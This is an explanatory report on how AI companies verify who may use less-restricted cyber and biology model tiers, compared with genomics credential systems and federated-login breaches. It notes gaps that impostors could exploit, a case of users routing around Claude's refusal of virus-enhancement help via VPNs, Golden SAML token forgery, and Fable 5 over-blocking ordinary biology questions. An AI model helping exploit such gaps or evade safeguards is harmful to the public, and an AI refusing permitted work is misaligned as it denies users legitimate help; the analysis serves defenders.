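In April, about 50 chosen organisations could use a Mythos model. By October, an independent researcher on an individual plan costing about $20 a month could apply for access, although Mythos needs separate usage credits on Pro, the cheapest paid plan. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it had been building classifiers that would let it share Mythos-class models without putting their offensive abilities in the wrong hands. The wider release therefore depends on those classifiers much more than Glasswing did.

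Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access, the tier meant for attacks on power grids and interbank transfer systems, and need no new approval for current models. New applicants must show that they need to make such attacks, whereas Anthropic picked members in April for the importance of their software.

### What applicants have to prove

Persona, which OpenAI also uses, checks every applicant's identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation must also give the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Digital driving licences are not accepted, although the latest US federal identity guidelines allow for digital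 wallets.

For Defense Access, the applicant then describes the security work, attests to the controls and accepts the terms. Red Team Access requires more evidence, which varies with the kind of applicant.

- A testing firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, or an accreditation such as CREST. It can also be a listing as an authority that assigns numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a recent credit there for finding one.
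- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
- An in-house team gives its name, its leader and its rough size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It adds proof of the organisation's security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. It must also show its own skill through certificates, public research or a redacted report.
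- A government team needs the same as an in-house team, without the proof of a wider security programme.

These items differ in who vouches for them.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently checkable | Registry entries, accreditations, vulnerability credits | The body that runs the register | Whether the applicant really acts for the organisation named |
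| Documentary | Audit reports, redacted test reports, contracts, client references | An auditor, a client or the applicant | Whether the document is genuine and complete |
| Self-attested | Background checks, managed devices, outbound network controls, advance approval of tests | The applicant | Whether the statement is true |

An item's category can depend on how the applicant presents it. An ISO certificate is checkable if the issuer lists it online, and documentary if the applicant uploads a copy. Anthropic asks for links to registers and issuers' pages where they exist, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

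The evidence can be checkable but still weak, because Anthropic sets no minimum severity for the CVE credit. One credit for a minor flaw in an obscure program could apparently meet the evidence requirement for a whole firm. However, Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

An applicant could also impersonate a testing firm, since anyone can link to a firm's accreditation. Anthropic requires the name on the evidence to match the organisation it is verifying, but an impostor would apply under the firm's name. The photo ID identifies the applicant but doesn't show that the firm sent them. The email address is probably a better safeguard, because Anthropic asks organisations to apply from an account on their own domain, but it adds "if applicable", which leaves room for exceptions.

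The self-attested controls matter most after Anthropic approves a team. A background check might stop a tester with a record of fraud from using Red Team Access, but Anthropic has only the employer's word that the check took place. It also has only the team's word that tests are approved in advance. The team confirms this when it applies, and the confirmation doesn't link any later request to a system the team is permitted to attack. Daybreak has the same gap.

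Anthropic may refuse an application for reasons that have little to do with documents. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether a government could compel access and whether someone might divert the model to other uses. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

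Applicants for Specialized Access must also show that they are authorised to test systems of this kind and specify what they can't do under Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier in collaboration with the US government.

### From an approved organisation to a person

Anthropic approves an organisation, and someone there must then decide which people benefit from the approval. A bank that uses both Claude Enterprise and the Claude Console, where programmers manage their API use, has two Anthropic organisations and must apply for each.

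In Claude Enterprise, an owner adds the programme to a custom role and assigns that role to groups. The analyst gets the tier if she is in one of those groups and her own role is set to "Custom". Built-in roles don't include the programme, so an owner who switches it on for everyone else may still get refusals. A user with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, as in OpenAI's workspaces. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* also warns that anyone who can manage identity and access settings can widen their own access. That person may work in IT and have no connection with the security team.

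The groups can come from the bank's directory through SCIM. Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* describes two ways this can go wrong.

If the bank's "red team" group contains a "contractors" group, Claude ignores the nested group and the contractors get no access through it. This is safer than giving them access by mistake. But some directories flatten nested groups before sending them, so every contractor is listed as a direct member and gets the same access as the testers.

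The other fault concerns the "Custom" setting. If the directory also controls members' roles, the next full sync can return the analyst to a built-in role, which removes her access to the tier. The audit log does not record the change, so it may take a while to work out why Claude has started refusing her requests.

The Console is divided into workspaces, each with its own members and credentials. An administrator adds the approved people to a workspace and turns the programme on there. The default workspace is not eligible. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the programme applies only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements, and the Console shows which requirement a workspace fails. Anthropic can therefore enforce some rules itself, such as how soon an API key expires.

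The Console counts seats for the two higher tiers, and every administrator of the organisation takes one. If the bank has 72 testers and three administrators who are not testers, they fill all 75 seats of Red Team Access. If the bank then makes someone in finance an administrator, it goes over the limit, and every workspace loses access until the bank removes somebody. This gives customers a strong reason to keep few administrators, but it could also stop a penetration test halfway through. Refusing access only to the 76th person would do less damage.

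The bank may add people to these tiers only if they belong to the team named in its application. Anthropic asks in-house teams for their leader and approximate headcount but not a list of members, so it can count the users but must rely on the bank to identify them.

Customers on smaller plans have less control over who gets Defense Access. On a Pro, Max or Ultra plan, access covers the one approved person and starts automatically. On a Team plan, it applies to every user and nobody can restrict it. A bookkeeper who shares a Team plan with two security engineers gets the same reduced refusals as they do. Team customers therefore can't follow Anthropic's advice to withhold access from people who don't do security work.

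### Linked cloud accounts

Many companies use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their requests arrive under a cloud account, so Anthropic needs to know which cloud accounts belong to an approved organisation. In July, a customer on Microsoft's platform entered its account numbers in the application form, but such numbers only identify an account and don't prove who controls it.

Customers now link the account first. For Amazon Web Services (AWS), someone at the bank signs in to Anthropic's verification portal, enters the bank's 12-digit AWS account number and uses a link or command from the portal to create a special role inside that account. The person then uses the portal to verify the role. For Google and Microsoft, the person runs a command from the portal. A stranger who knows the account number can't complete this step, because it requires administrator rights in the account.

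The link shows that the same person, or people working together, controlled the Anthropic account and the cloud account when they were linked. It doesn't show whether the bank owns the cloud account or who uses it. The cloud company's own permission system determines who can use it. On Amazon's version of the Claude platform, for instance, AWS permissions control even sign-in to the Console, according to AWS's *Using the Claude Console*. A bank that has given hundreds of engineers broad rights in its AWS account should review those rights before it turns on the tier.

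Customers can also join the programme through other companies' software. Cursor, a coding tool, offered it to enterprise customers in June, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Each customer applied for one group of users within Cursor and made its agreement directly with Anthropic. Groups from the company directory didn't work, so a security team already listed there had to create a new group in Cursor. Specialized Access is not available through such platforms.

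### Retained data as a condition

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme so it can look for misuse. At first, customers with zero data retention could not join, and *Cyber Use Case*, the application form from the spring, told them to speak to their sales representative. By July, API customers could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on and leave their other traffic unchanged. In June, Cursor similarly stopped applying its privacy setting to the verified model but kept it for other models in the same conversation.

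Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models may now use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

By default, the programme requires human review of automated safety alerts. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so most Bedrock customers can't take part. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

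### Replacing API keys

Anthropic's first defence against stolen API keys is to make keys expire. Defense Access has allowed only Console keys that last seven days or less.

Suppose the bank replaces its key every seven days, and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment in that period. The key's remaining life is then equally likely to be anything from zero to seven days, with an average of 3.5 days, or 84 hours. The thief has a six in seven chance of being able to use the key for at least a full day.

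That is far better than a key that never expires, but it is still long enough for an attack like the five-hour one in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The average also assumes that the thief copies the key only once. If he can still read the file where the program stores the key, he will get the next one too.

On 15 December 2026 Anthropic ends the use of API keys for Defense Access in the Console and starts to require phishing-resistant login. It recommends replacing the keys with workload identity federation. Applicants for the higher tiers attest that they replace keys every seven days, yet Anthropic requires them to turn keys off entirely in the Console. The attestation may be meant for other platforms.

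Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains the method, which closely resembles the federated login described earlier, except that a program logs in instead of the analyst. An administrator does the first three steps once, and the program repeats the others.

1. The administrator registers the bank's computing platform as an issuer, with its exact address and a source for its public keys.
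2. The administrator creates a service account, which is a named identity for a program, and adds it to the workspace that has the tier.
3. The administrator writes a rule to connect the two. For example, a token from the bank's platform may act as this service account if the token's subject is the exploit-testing program.
4. The platform gives the program a signed token that identifies it.
5. The program sends this token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use. Anthropic checks the signature and every condition in the rule.
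6. Anthropic returns an access token, which the program attaches to its requests. The program repeats the exchange before this token expires.

The access token lasts an hour by default, or ten minutes if the administrator accepts the settings in Anthropic's setup wizard. It can't last longer than twice the remaining life of the platform's token, though it always lasts at least one minute.

Anthropic's software normally replaces an access token two minutes before it expires. With the default 60-minute lifetime, a token copied at a random moment therefore remains valid for two to 60 minutes, or 31 on average. With a ten-minute lifetime, the average is six minutes. The platform's token is also a poor target for theft, because Anthropic by default accepts a token with a unique identifier only once. An administrator can turn off this protection if the platform cannot issue new tokens often enough.

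Federation doesn't stop a thief who controls the machine, because he can ask the platform for new tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that the method is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the tokens. Careless rules are also dangerous, because a condition on the subject can end in a wildcard. If the bank accepts every program whose name starts with "prod", its customer chatbot may qualify along with the exploit tester.

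If a program has both an API key and federation settings, Anthropic's software uses the key. A program being moved from keys to federation can therefore appear to work while still using the old key. To complete the move, the administrator has to remove the key from every place that supplies it, check that federation has taken over, and then delete the key in the Console.

Small customers don't need a corporate login system for this. They can use tokens from GitHub Actions, a widely used service for running automated jobs. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a login command for people who work interactively, which also avoids a stored key. Each service account has its own audit trail, so the bank can see which program made a request. It couldn't do this with a shared key.

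### Work for customers

Approval covers internal use: security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal, even though the researcher is looking for flaws in someone else's system. An organisation that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product, of which Anthropic distinguishes three types.

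In a managed service, only the firm's staff use Claude, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or patched code. A penetration tester who works for clients would normally apply under this category. If a bank hires outside testers, the testers apply and the bank doesn't need to.

A constrained product is a tool that customers operate themselves, such as a scanner that returns a list of patches. They can start it and perhaps configure it, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for such products only when the work is defensive and done under Defense Access with data retention on.

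Any other product for customers is unconstrained, including one that passes their prompts to the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

The distinctions follow from Anthropic's view, set out in August, that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a suggested patch has much less opportunity to do so. A patch can still show an attacker where the flaw was, but the attacker would still have to work out the exploit.

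An approved firm that gave its customers direct access would in effect decide who gets reduced refusals, and it would have a commercial reason to approve them. The firm's accreditation and background checks do not cover its customers. Serving customers without approval is therefore grounds for removal from the programme.

An approved firm can offer its customers an ordinary service on Claude by keeping their traffic in a Console workspace that the programme doesn't cover. A Team customer can't separate the two, because access covers the whole organisation, so it shouldn't serve customers from that account without approval. These rules are clearer than OpenAI's rules on consultancies but, like OpenAI's, depend mostly on honesty and monitoring.

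### Delays, false refusals and small applicants

Anthropic has changed its review targets several times. In July it aimed to decide within two business days, and in early October within seven. It later set targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. On cloud platforms, access to Mythos takes about another five business days after approval.

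Applicants can't correct an application after submitting it, and they have to wait seven days to reapply after a refusal. Anthropic grants a lower tier to applicants who qualify for one while it reviews the rest of their request, but even two days is a long wait for a team responding to a break-in.

In July Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. It offers a form for reporting such blocks. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a developer of security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable in Cursor. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor did not yet offer a way to apply.

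The evidence rules are hardest on very small firms. A consultant who works alone can't meet the requirement for two certified testers, so she needs a credit, membership or accreditation in her firm's name. Discoveries she reported under her own name before founding the firm may not count. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing.

A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym can't join any tier without showing Persona a government ID, even if she has a strong login and public record.

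## Researcher credentials in the life sciences

Genetics archives had to decide who could use sensitive material long before AI developers did. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, and Europe has the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA). Both hold DNA sequences and medical details from study participants. A genome can identify the person it came from even after names are removed, so the archives put this data under controlled access.

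A cancer geneticist who wants access to a set of tumour genomes first describes her project in an application. An official who can sign for her university usually countersigns it. A data access committee then checks whether the project fits the participants' consent. If the participants agreed only to cancer research, the committee would turn down a study of intelligence. Approval covers named datasets for a limited time.

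The archive, like an AI developer, relies on other people's statements about the applicant. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) is an international body that writes standards for sharing genetic data. Its *Researcher Identities* describes the access processes at such archives as "fraught with difficulties". GA4GH's remedy was a common format for statements about researchers, which a university, a committee or another body can issue and any archive can check.

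### Passports and visas

GA4GH calls each signed statement a visa and a researcher's collection of them a passport. There are five standard types of visa.

- AffiliationAndRole gives the researcher's position at an institution, such as faculty or student.
- ResearcherStatus shows that somebody recognises her as a genuine researcher under a published definition.
- AcceptedTermsAndPolicies shows that she has accepted a particular set of terms.
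- ControlledAccessGrants shows that a committee has given her access to a particular dataset.
- LinkedIdentities shows that two accounts belong to the same person.

An issuer signs each visa, and a broker gathers the visas into a passport. At the archive, a component called the clearinghouse checks the visas and applies the archive's rule. The issuer need not be the body that makes the statement in the visa. A committee of five academics, for example, is unlikely to run token-signing software. In a demonstration service from GA4GH, the broker stores each user's visas, and a user with at least one can obtain a passport.

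GA4GH puts the substance of a visa in six fields, of which the last two are optional.

- "Type" is one of the five types above, or a custom one.
- "Value" is the content of the claim, such as a role at a university or the address of a dataset.
- "Source" is the organisation that made the claim.
- "Asserted" is the time at which it did so.
- "By" gives the kind of person or system behind the claim. It can be the researcher herself, a peer, a signing official, a data access committee or the organisation's computer system.
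- "Conditions" lists other visas that the passport must contain for this one to count.

The "by" field is unusually frank for a credential, since an ordinary login assertion doesn't show who typed in a job title.

### One access decision

Suppose the geneticist, whose passport contains four visas, asks for the tumour genomes on 10 December 2026. The archive requires a committee's approval to use the dataset, recognised researcher status, accepted terms, and confirmation within the past 60 days that she still has her post.

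| Type | Value | Source | By | Asserted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffiliationAndRole | Faculty at her university | Her university | Computer system | 1 November 2026 | None |
| ResearcherStatus | Published definition of a genuine researcher | Her university | Signing official | 2 March 2026 | None |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | The archive's terms | The archive | Herself | 3 March 2026 | None |
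| ControlledAccessGrants | The tumour dataset | The committee's institute | Data access committee | 20 March 2026 | She must hold a faculty post at her university, confirmed by its system or a signing official |

GA4GH requires validation before anyone uses a visa for identity or authorisation. The clearinghouse could work through her request as follows.

1. It checks each visa's signature, issuer and expiry time. A visa can include the address of the keys that verify it, so the clearinghouse must use only addresses it already trusts. Otherwise a forger could sign his own visa and point to his own keys.
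2. It confirms that all four visas concern the same person. If the university and the committee know her by different identifiers, she also needs a LinkedIdentities visa.
3. It looks for a grant that names this dataset and comes from the committee responsible for it. If the "by" field said the researcher had made the claim herself, the visa would show only that she says she has access.
4. It tests the condition on the grant. One affiliation visa must match every part of it, so she can't combine a student place at this university with a faculty post at another.
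5. It checks the age of the affiliation. The university confirmed her post 39 days earlier, which is within the 60-day limit.
6. It checks her researcher status and accepted terms, and then allows the request.

If she had resigned in November, the signature on her grant would still be valid. But once her affiliation visa expired and the university stopped confirming her post, the condition would fail and the archive would refuse her. Because access lapses without that confirmation, nobody would have to tell the committee that she had left or send a deactivation message to every service, as SCIM requires.

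A visa also records when the issuer signed it, which can be much later than the "asserted" time. An issuer could sign a new visa today from a two-year-old record, and a clearinghouse that checked only the signing time would treat the affiliation as new.

GA4GH's *Changes Between Versions 1.0 and 1.2* introduces separate labels for passports, visas and access tokens, replacing the generic label they shared. This makes it harder for software to accept one kind of token in place of another, although visas may keep the old label for compatibility. GA4GH also proposes to drop visas that double as access tokens. A clearinghouse could present such a visa to the issuer to learn whether it was still valid. The replacement is a self-contained signed document, which is simpler to check but remains usable until it expires, so issuers need to keep its lifetime short.

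NIH diverged from the standard for a while, and GA4GH designated version 1.1 an experimental release driven within NIH. A GA4GH registry lists the resulting custom visa, which combines several dbGaP authorisations in one token and gives more detail about each. An archive that supports only the standard visa types can't interpret it, so a researcher with a valid NIH approval might need special treatment elsewhere.

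### University logins and eduGAIN

Researchers must still log in to show that they are the people their visas describe. Most universities already run an identity provider for their staff and students, and most countries with a sizeable research system have a national federation that connects these providers to academic services. eduGAIN links the national federations, so the geneticist can use her university password to log in to an archive in another country.

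eduGAIN does this by distributing settings. Each national federation registers its universities and services, and publishes their addresses and public keys. eduGAIN combines and signs these lists, and the federations pass them on. When the geneticist picks her university from a menu at the archive, the archive looks up the university's address and keys, and the login then works like the analyst's at the bank. Without such a system, 1,000 universities and 500 services would have to exchange settings in 500,000 pairs.

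eduGAIN doesn't authenticate anyone or check the geneticist's job. It tells the archive which keys belong to her university, and the university supplies the rest. Universities often limit what they send for privacy reasons, so she may log in successfully while the archive receives an opaque identifier and no affiliation.

The same affiliation can also cover very different people. Academic federations use "member" for faculty, staff, students and others with the usual privileges of the institution, so a professor of virology and a first-year history student are both members.

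### What the REFEDS Assurance Framework adds

REFEDS is an international group for the organisations that run academic federations. Its Assurance Framework lets a university attach standard values to a login to indicate how far the service can rely on the information. The values cover three subjects.

- An identifier value shows whether the user's identifier belongs to one person and will never pass to another.
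- A proofing value gives the strength of the identity check as low, medium or high. Another value shows that the university considers the account good enough for its own internal systems.
- A freshness value shows how soon the affiliation reflects a person's departure, either within 31 days or within one day.

Like NIST, REFEDS treats the strength of the login separately, in profiles, one of which covers multi-factor authentication. Unlike NIST's scales, the REFEDS framework also measures how up to date an affiliation is, which may be its most useful part for an archive.

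Universities declare the values themselves. They have little reason to lie about whether they checked a geneticist's passport, but they can misjudge their own procedures or fail to update the values when those procedures change. A service must also decide how to treat universities that send no values.

Under the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect 4 Identity Assurance*, the identity provider instead sends the verified data with details of how it checked them, and the relying party does its own risk assessment. This suits a bank or hospital that has to satisfy its own regulator. A small archive may prefer a single assurance rating, such as "medium", to a description of how a foreign university checked someone's documents.

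Even good values leave a gap between a researcher's departure and the expiry of her visa. Suppose the geneticist leaves on 1 December and her university promises to update affiliations within 31 days. On 31 December its system can still confirm that she is faculty. If the resulting visa lasts 30 days, it expires on 30 January, 60 days after her departure. The archive's own limit on age won't catch this, because the university made a new statement from an old record, which gave the visa a recent "asserted" date. A one-day freshness value with a one-day visa would reduce the gap to about two days.

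### A proxy between universities and resources

University directories are a poor place to record who is on a research project. A geneticist may belong to a consortium of 40 institutions that decides for itself who works on which data, and none of the institutions' IT departments knows the full list. Under the AARC Blueprint, an architecture for research logins developed by an EU-funded project, the consortium manages its own membership records.

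The Blueprint puts a proxy between the universities and the resources. The proxy acts as a single service for the universities and as a single identity provider for the resources. The consortium keeps its groups in a membership service alongside the proxy. A typical sequence has five steps.

1. A group manager in the consortium invites the geneticist to join the "tumour analysis" group.
2. She accepts by logging in at her university through eduGAIN. The membership service gives her an identifier of its own and records her membership, perhaps with an end date.
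3. Later she opens an analysis tool, which sends her to the proxy. The proxy sends her to her university to log in.
4. The proxy takes the university's assertion, adds her groups and creates a new assertion in whatever format the tool uses.
5. The tool checks the proxy's signature and admits members of the group.

Connecting 40 universities directly to 25 tools would take 1,000 connections, while connecting each university and each tool to the proxy takes 65. European life scientists have a shared system of this kind, Life Science Login, which can also supply GA4GH passports.

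The geneticist can keep her project identity when she moves to another university, which is convenient. But if a university dismisses her for misconduct and she still has a login elsewhere, she remains in the group until a manager removes her or her membership expires. The consortium can prevent this by tying membership to a current affiliation, but this also locks out colleagues who are between jobs.

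The tools also receive the proxy's signature instead of the university's, so they cannot check the original evidence and must rely on the proxy to pass on the assurance values accurately. A careless group manager then has the same power over the tools as the bank's directory administrator had over the cybersecurity tier.

### Affiliation and permission for an experiment

A data access committee protects the people whose genomes are in an archive, but the main danger with a biology model is that its answers might help somebody make a pathogen more harmful. A geneticist's faculty post and permission to use tumour data don't show whether she is competent to work with a dangerous virus, or whether her university has approved the work.

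Universities have committees that review the risks of research. According to Duke University's *DURC-PEPP Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a 2024 US policy that the government has since been revising, the university's biosafety committee decides whether research falls into either of the policy's two high-risk categories, weighs the risks against the benefits, and oversees a plan to reduce the risks. It works with the lead scientist throughout the award. The login assertion that Duke's identity provider would send to an outside service includes none of this information.

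Such reviews may also come too late to help an AI developer. A draft NIH biosafety policy covers biomedical research with biohazards "in laboratory settings". A scientist who is still designing an experiment with a model's help might not yet have anything for a committee to approve, although the model could contribute most at this stage.

Users with real research affiliations have made worrying requests. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) summarises five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 that involved scientists and state-backed research groups. In one, a user at a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through virtual private networks, which hide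 a user's location.

The cases don't show that these scientists wanted weapons, so the headline overstates them. Anthropic acknowledged that vaccine research often uses the same methods as work on harmful pathogens, and it withheld the scientists' names partly to avoid damaging legitimate research. Still, a rule admitting anyone with a research post would have admitted at least some users whom Anthropic chose to block. Anthropic also moved some suspicious accounts to older models, so its tiers can reduce a user's access as well as extend it.

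### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic at first restricted biology questions for all users. Claude Fable 5, the general version of its most capable model in the summer of 2026, blocked so many of them that ordinary users complained of false alarms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August but kept them for dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

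This did little for professionals. Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable models would still block professional work in biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to the Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

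In the same announcement, Anthropic offered a research plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories. The company verifies the principal investigator, who can then add the lab's researchers. The investigator's role resembles that of the group manager in the Blueprint. But the plan concerns usage and cost and doesn't lift the biology safeguards.

By September the access scheme had its present name, the Life Sciences Verification Program. It was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). If scientists outside the program sent Fable 5.1 a biology request, a safety classifier could pass it to Opus 5. Anthropic disclosed these switches, but they complicate research because two runs of the same analysis could come from different models. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model and every switch.

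In late November, Anthropic invited life scientists to apply for access in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on one test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards hardly affected performance on that mix of tasks. They could affect a virologist's work much more, because the blocks are concentrated in virology.

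Participants must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic mentions no exemption for life scientists like the one in its cyber programme, so a hospital laboratory with patient data may have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's announcements also give far less detail about the evidence it wants from life scientists than its cyber rules give for cyber applicants.

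### OpenAI's application form

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which appears to date from 2025, offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. When choosing them, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

A newer form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its mainline models. Organisations that need its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. An applicant for the mainline tier must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to apply on behalf of the organisation or the proposed users. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time.

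The organisation may use the access only for the work in its approved application. On the form, it also attests that it has misconduct policies with a way to report problems, basic controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected misuse or unauthorised access. It also covers OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of the organisation's credentials, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

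A principal investigator generally can't accept that last term for a university, so the contracts office has to be involved. This brings in an official who can vouch for the application, much as a signing official does for dbGaP. It also slows the process for a laboratory that only wants to analyse some sequences.

### How the form compares with a passport

Some of OpenAI's requirements have close equivalents among the visas, but others have none.

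| OpenAI's requirement | Closest visa | What the visa leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None, though the login can carry a REFEDS proofing value | Which documents the university checked |
| Affiliation | AffiliationAndRole | Whether she does biology there |
| Authority to apply | None | Whether she may commit the university to a contract |
| Suitable research purpose | ControlledAccessGrants | The purpose itself, because the visa names only the dataset |
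| Acceptance of terms | AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | Whether her acceptance binds the university |
| Misconduct policies and insider controls | None | Everything, because visas describe people and these belong to the organisation |

The two systems also handle changes differently. OpenAI's customers must report when an answer on the form is no longer accurate, and failure to do so is a material breach of contract, which carries a heavier penalty than any under the visa system. But if the investigator leaves and nobody remembers to report the change, OpenAI continues to rely on the old answer, whereas a visa expires automatically.

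Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it accepts federated research credentials for biology access. OpenAI's form has a field for an organisation ID but none for a GA4GH passport or an eduGAIN login. Anthropic's announcements about its programme don't mention either credential. A university may well connect its own login service to ordinary ChatGPT or Claude accounts, but that does not replace the biology review.

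There are reasonable grounds for this. Drug companies and biotech start-ups mostly sit outside academic federations, so the developers would need a second process anyway. A passport would also spare reviewers only the task of confirming that a professor works where she says she does, which is easier than judging her purpose. GA4GH has a process for custom visa types, and a biosafety committee could in principle use one to certify an approved experiment. But OpenAI or Anthropic would still need to decide which committees to trust, and they would need a classifier to classify each prompt as part of the approved experiment or not.

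### Managed access for biological AI tools

The problem extends beyond chatbots to biological AI tools, which are specialised models that learn from DNA, protein or similar data and can predict structures or design new molecules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has proposed managed access for these tools. Developers would set access conditions according to each tool's risk, leaving low-risk tools open and checking that users of riskier ones have a legitimate need.

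This proposal has to work for developers with far fewer resources than OpenAI. University groups build many of these tools and often publish the code and weights, partly because other scientists expect to inspect and reuse them. A group of six people can't run identity checks, review research plans and monitor use for thousands of applicants. Google DeepMind had the resources of a large company when it restricted the weights of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, to approved academic users.

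Federated credentials would probably help these small groups most. NTI's proposal is a policy framework and has no login service that could accept such credentials, but a group that hosts its tool online could put it behind an existing research proxy and get logins, affiliations and managed groups without building them. Most of its users would already have accounts at universities in eduGAIN. A current research post and acceptance of the terms might be enough for access to a tool of moderate risk, but someone with the right expertise would still have to read each application to use a tool that could redesign a virus.

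## When a federated login vouches for the wrong person

A university group that puts its biology tool behind a research proxy no longer has to run its own logins, but it has to trust the ones the proxy passes on. A model provider that accepts a bank's single sign-on has to trust the bank's logins in the same way. Attackers and researchers have repeatedly found ways to make a service accept the wrong person, either by forging an assertion (the message that tells the service who the user is) or by using a genuine one that the service misinterprets.

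In one of these findings, a researcher got into old ChatGPT accounts after buying a failed company's domain. The published reports of the others concern email, office software and cloud servers. It is fairly safe to infer that they are also relevant to access tiers, because model providers use the same login standards.

### A consumer key that opened government mailboxes

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at the US State and Commerce Departments. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, links the group to China and lists 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals as victims, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

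Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to sign its own login tokens. These tokens should have worked only for consumer mail. But at customers' request, Microsoft had listed the signing keys for consumer and enterprise accounts at a single address, and it hadn't properly updated the software that services used to tell the two kinds apart. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted the tokens because a genuine Microsoft key had signed them, without checking whether that key had authority to sign for enterprise accounts.

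The key was also still active after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Staff received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security team saw unusual access to the department's email. The next day an alert the team had written went off, and the department contacted Microsoft. The alert used a log of opened mailbox items, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. By 27 June it had invalidated the key and cleared the credentials derived from it.

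The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key, despite pursuing 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 the company had published a post saying the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a record of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of such a dump, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

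### Golden SAML

An organisation that runs its own identity provider can have its signing key stolen. Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, described the consequences using the example of AD FS, Microsoft's software for running federated login on a company's own servers. An attacker who copies the AD FS signing key can forge an assertion for any user, with any role and any expiry time. Neither multi-factor login nor changing the victim's password stops the attacker, because he never logs in at the identity provider.

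Reiner stressed that the technique doesn't depend on a flaw in SAML or in any identity provider, so there is nothing to patch. The relying party's usual checks all pass because the issuer is right, the signature is valid, and the attacker has filled in the correct audience. Amazon's cloud refuses assertions made more than five minutes earlier, but someone with the key can make a new one.

The SolarWinds attackers broke into many organisations through their network management software and often used Golden SAML to keep their access to victims' services, according to Dark Reading's *Echoes of SolarWinds in New 'Silver SAML' Attack Technique* (2024).

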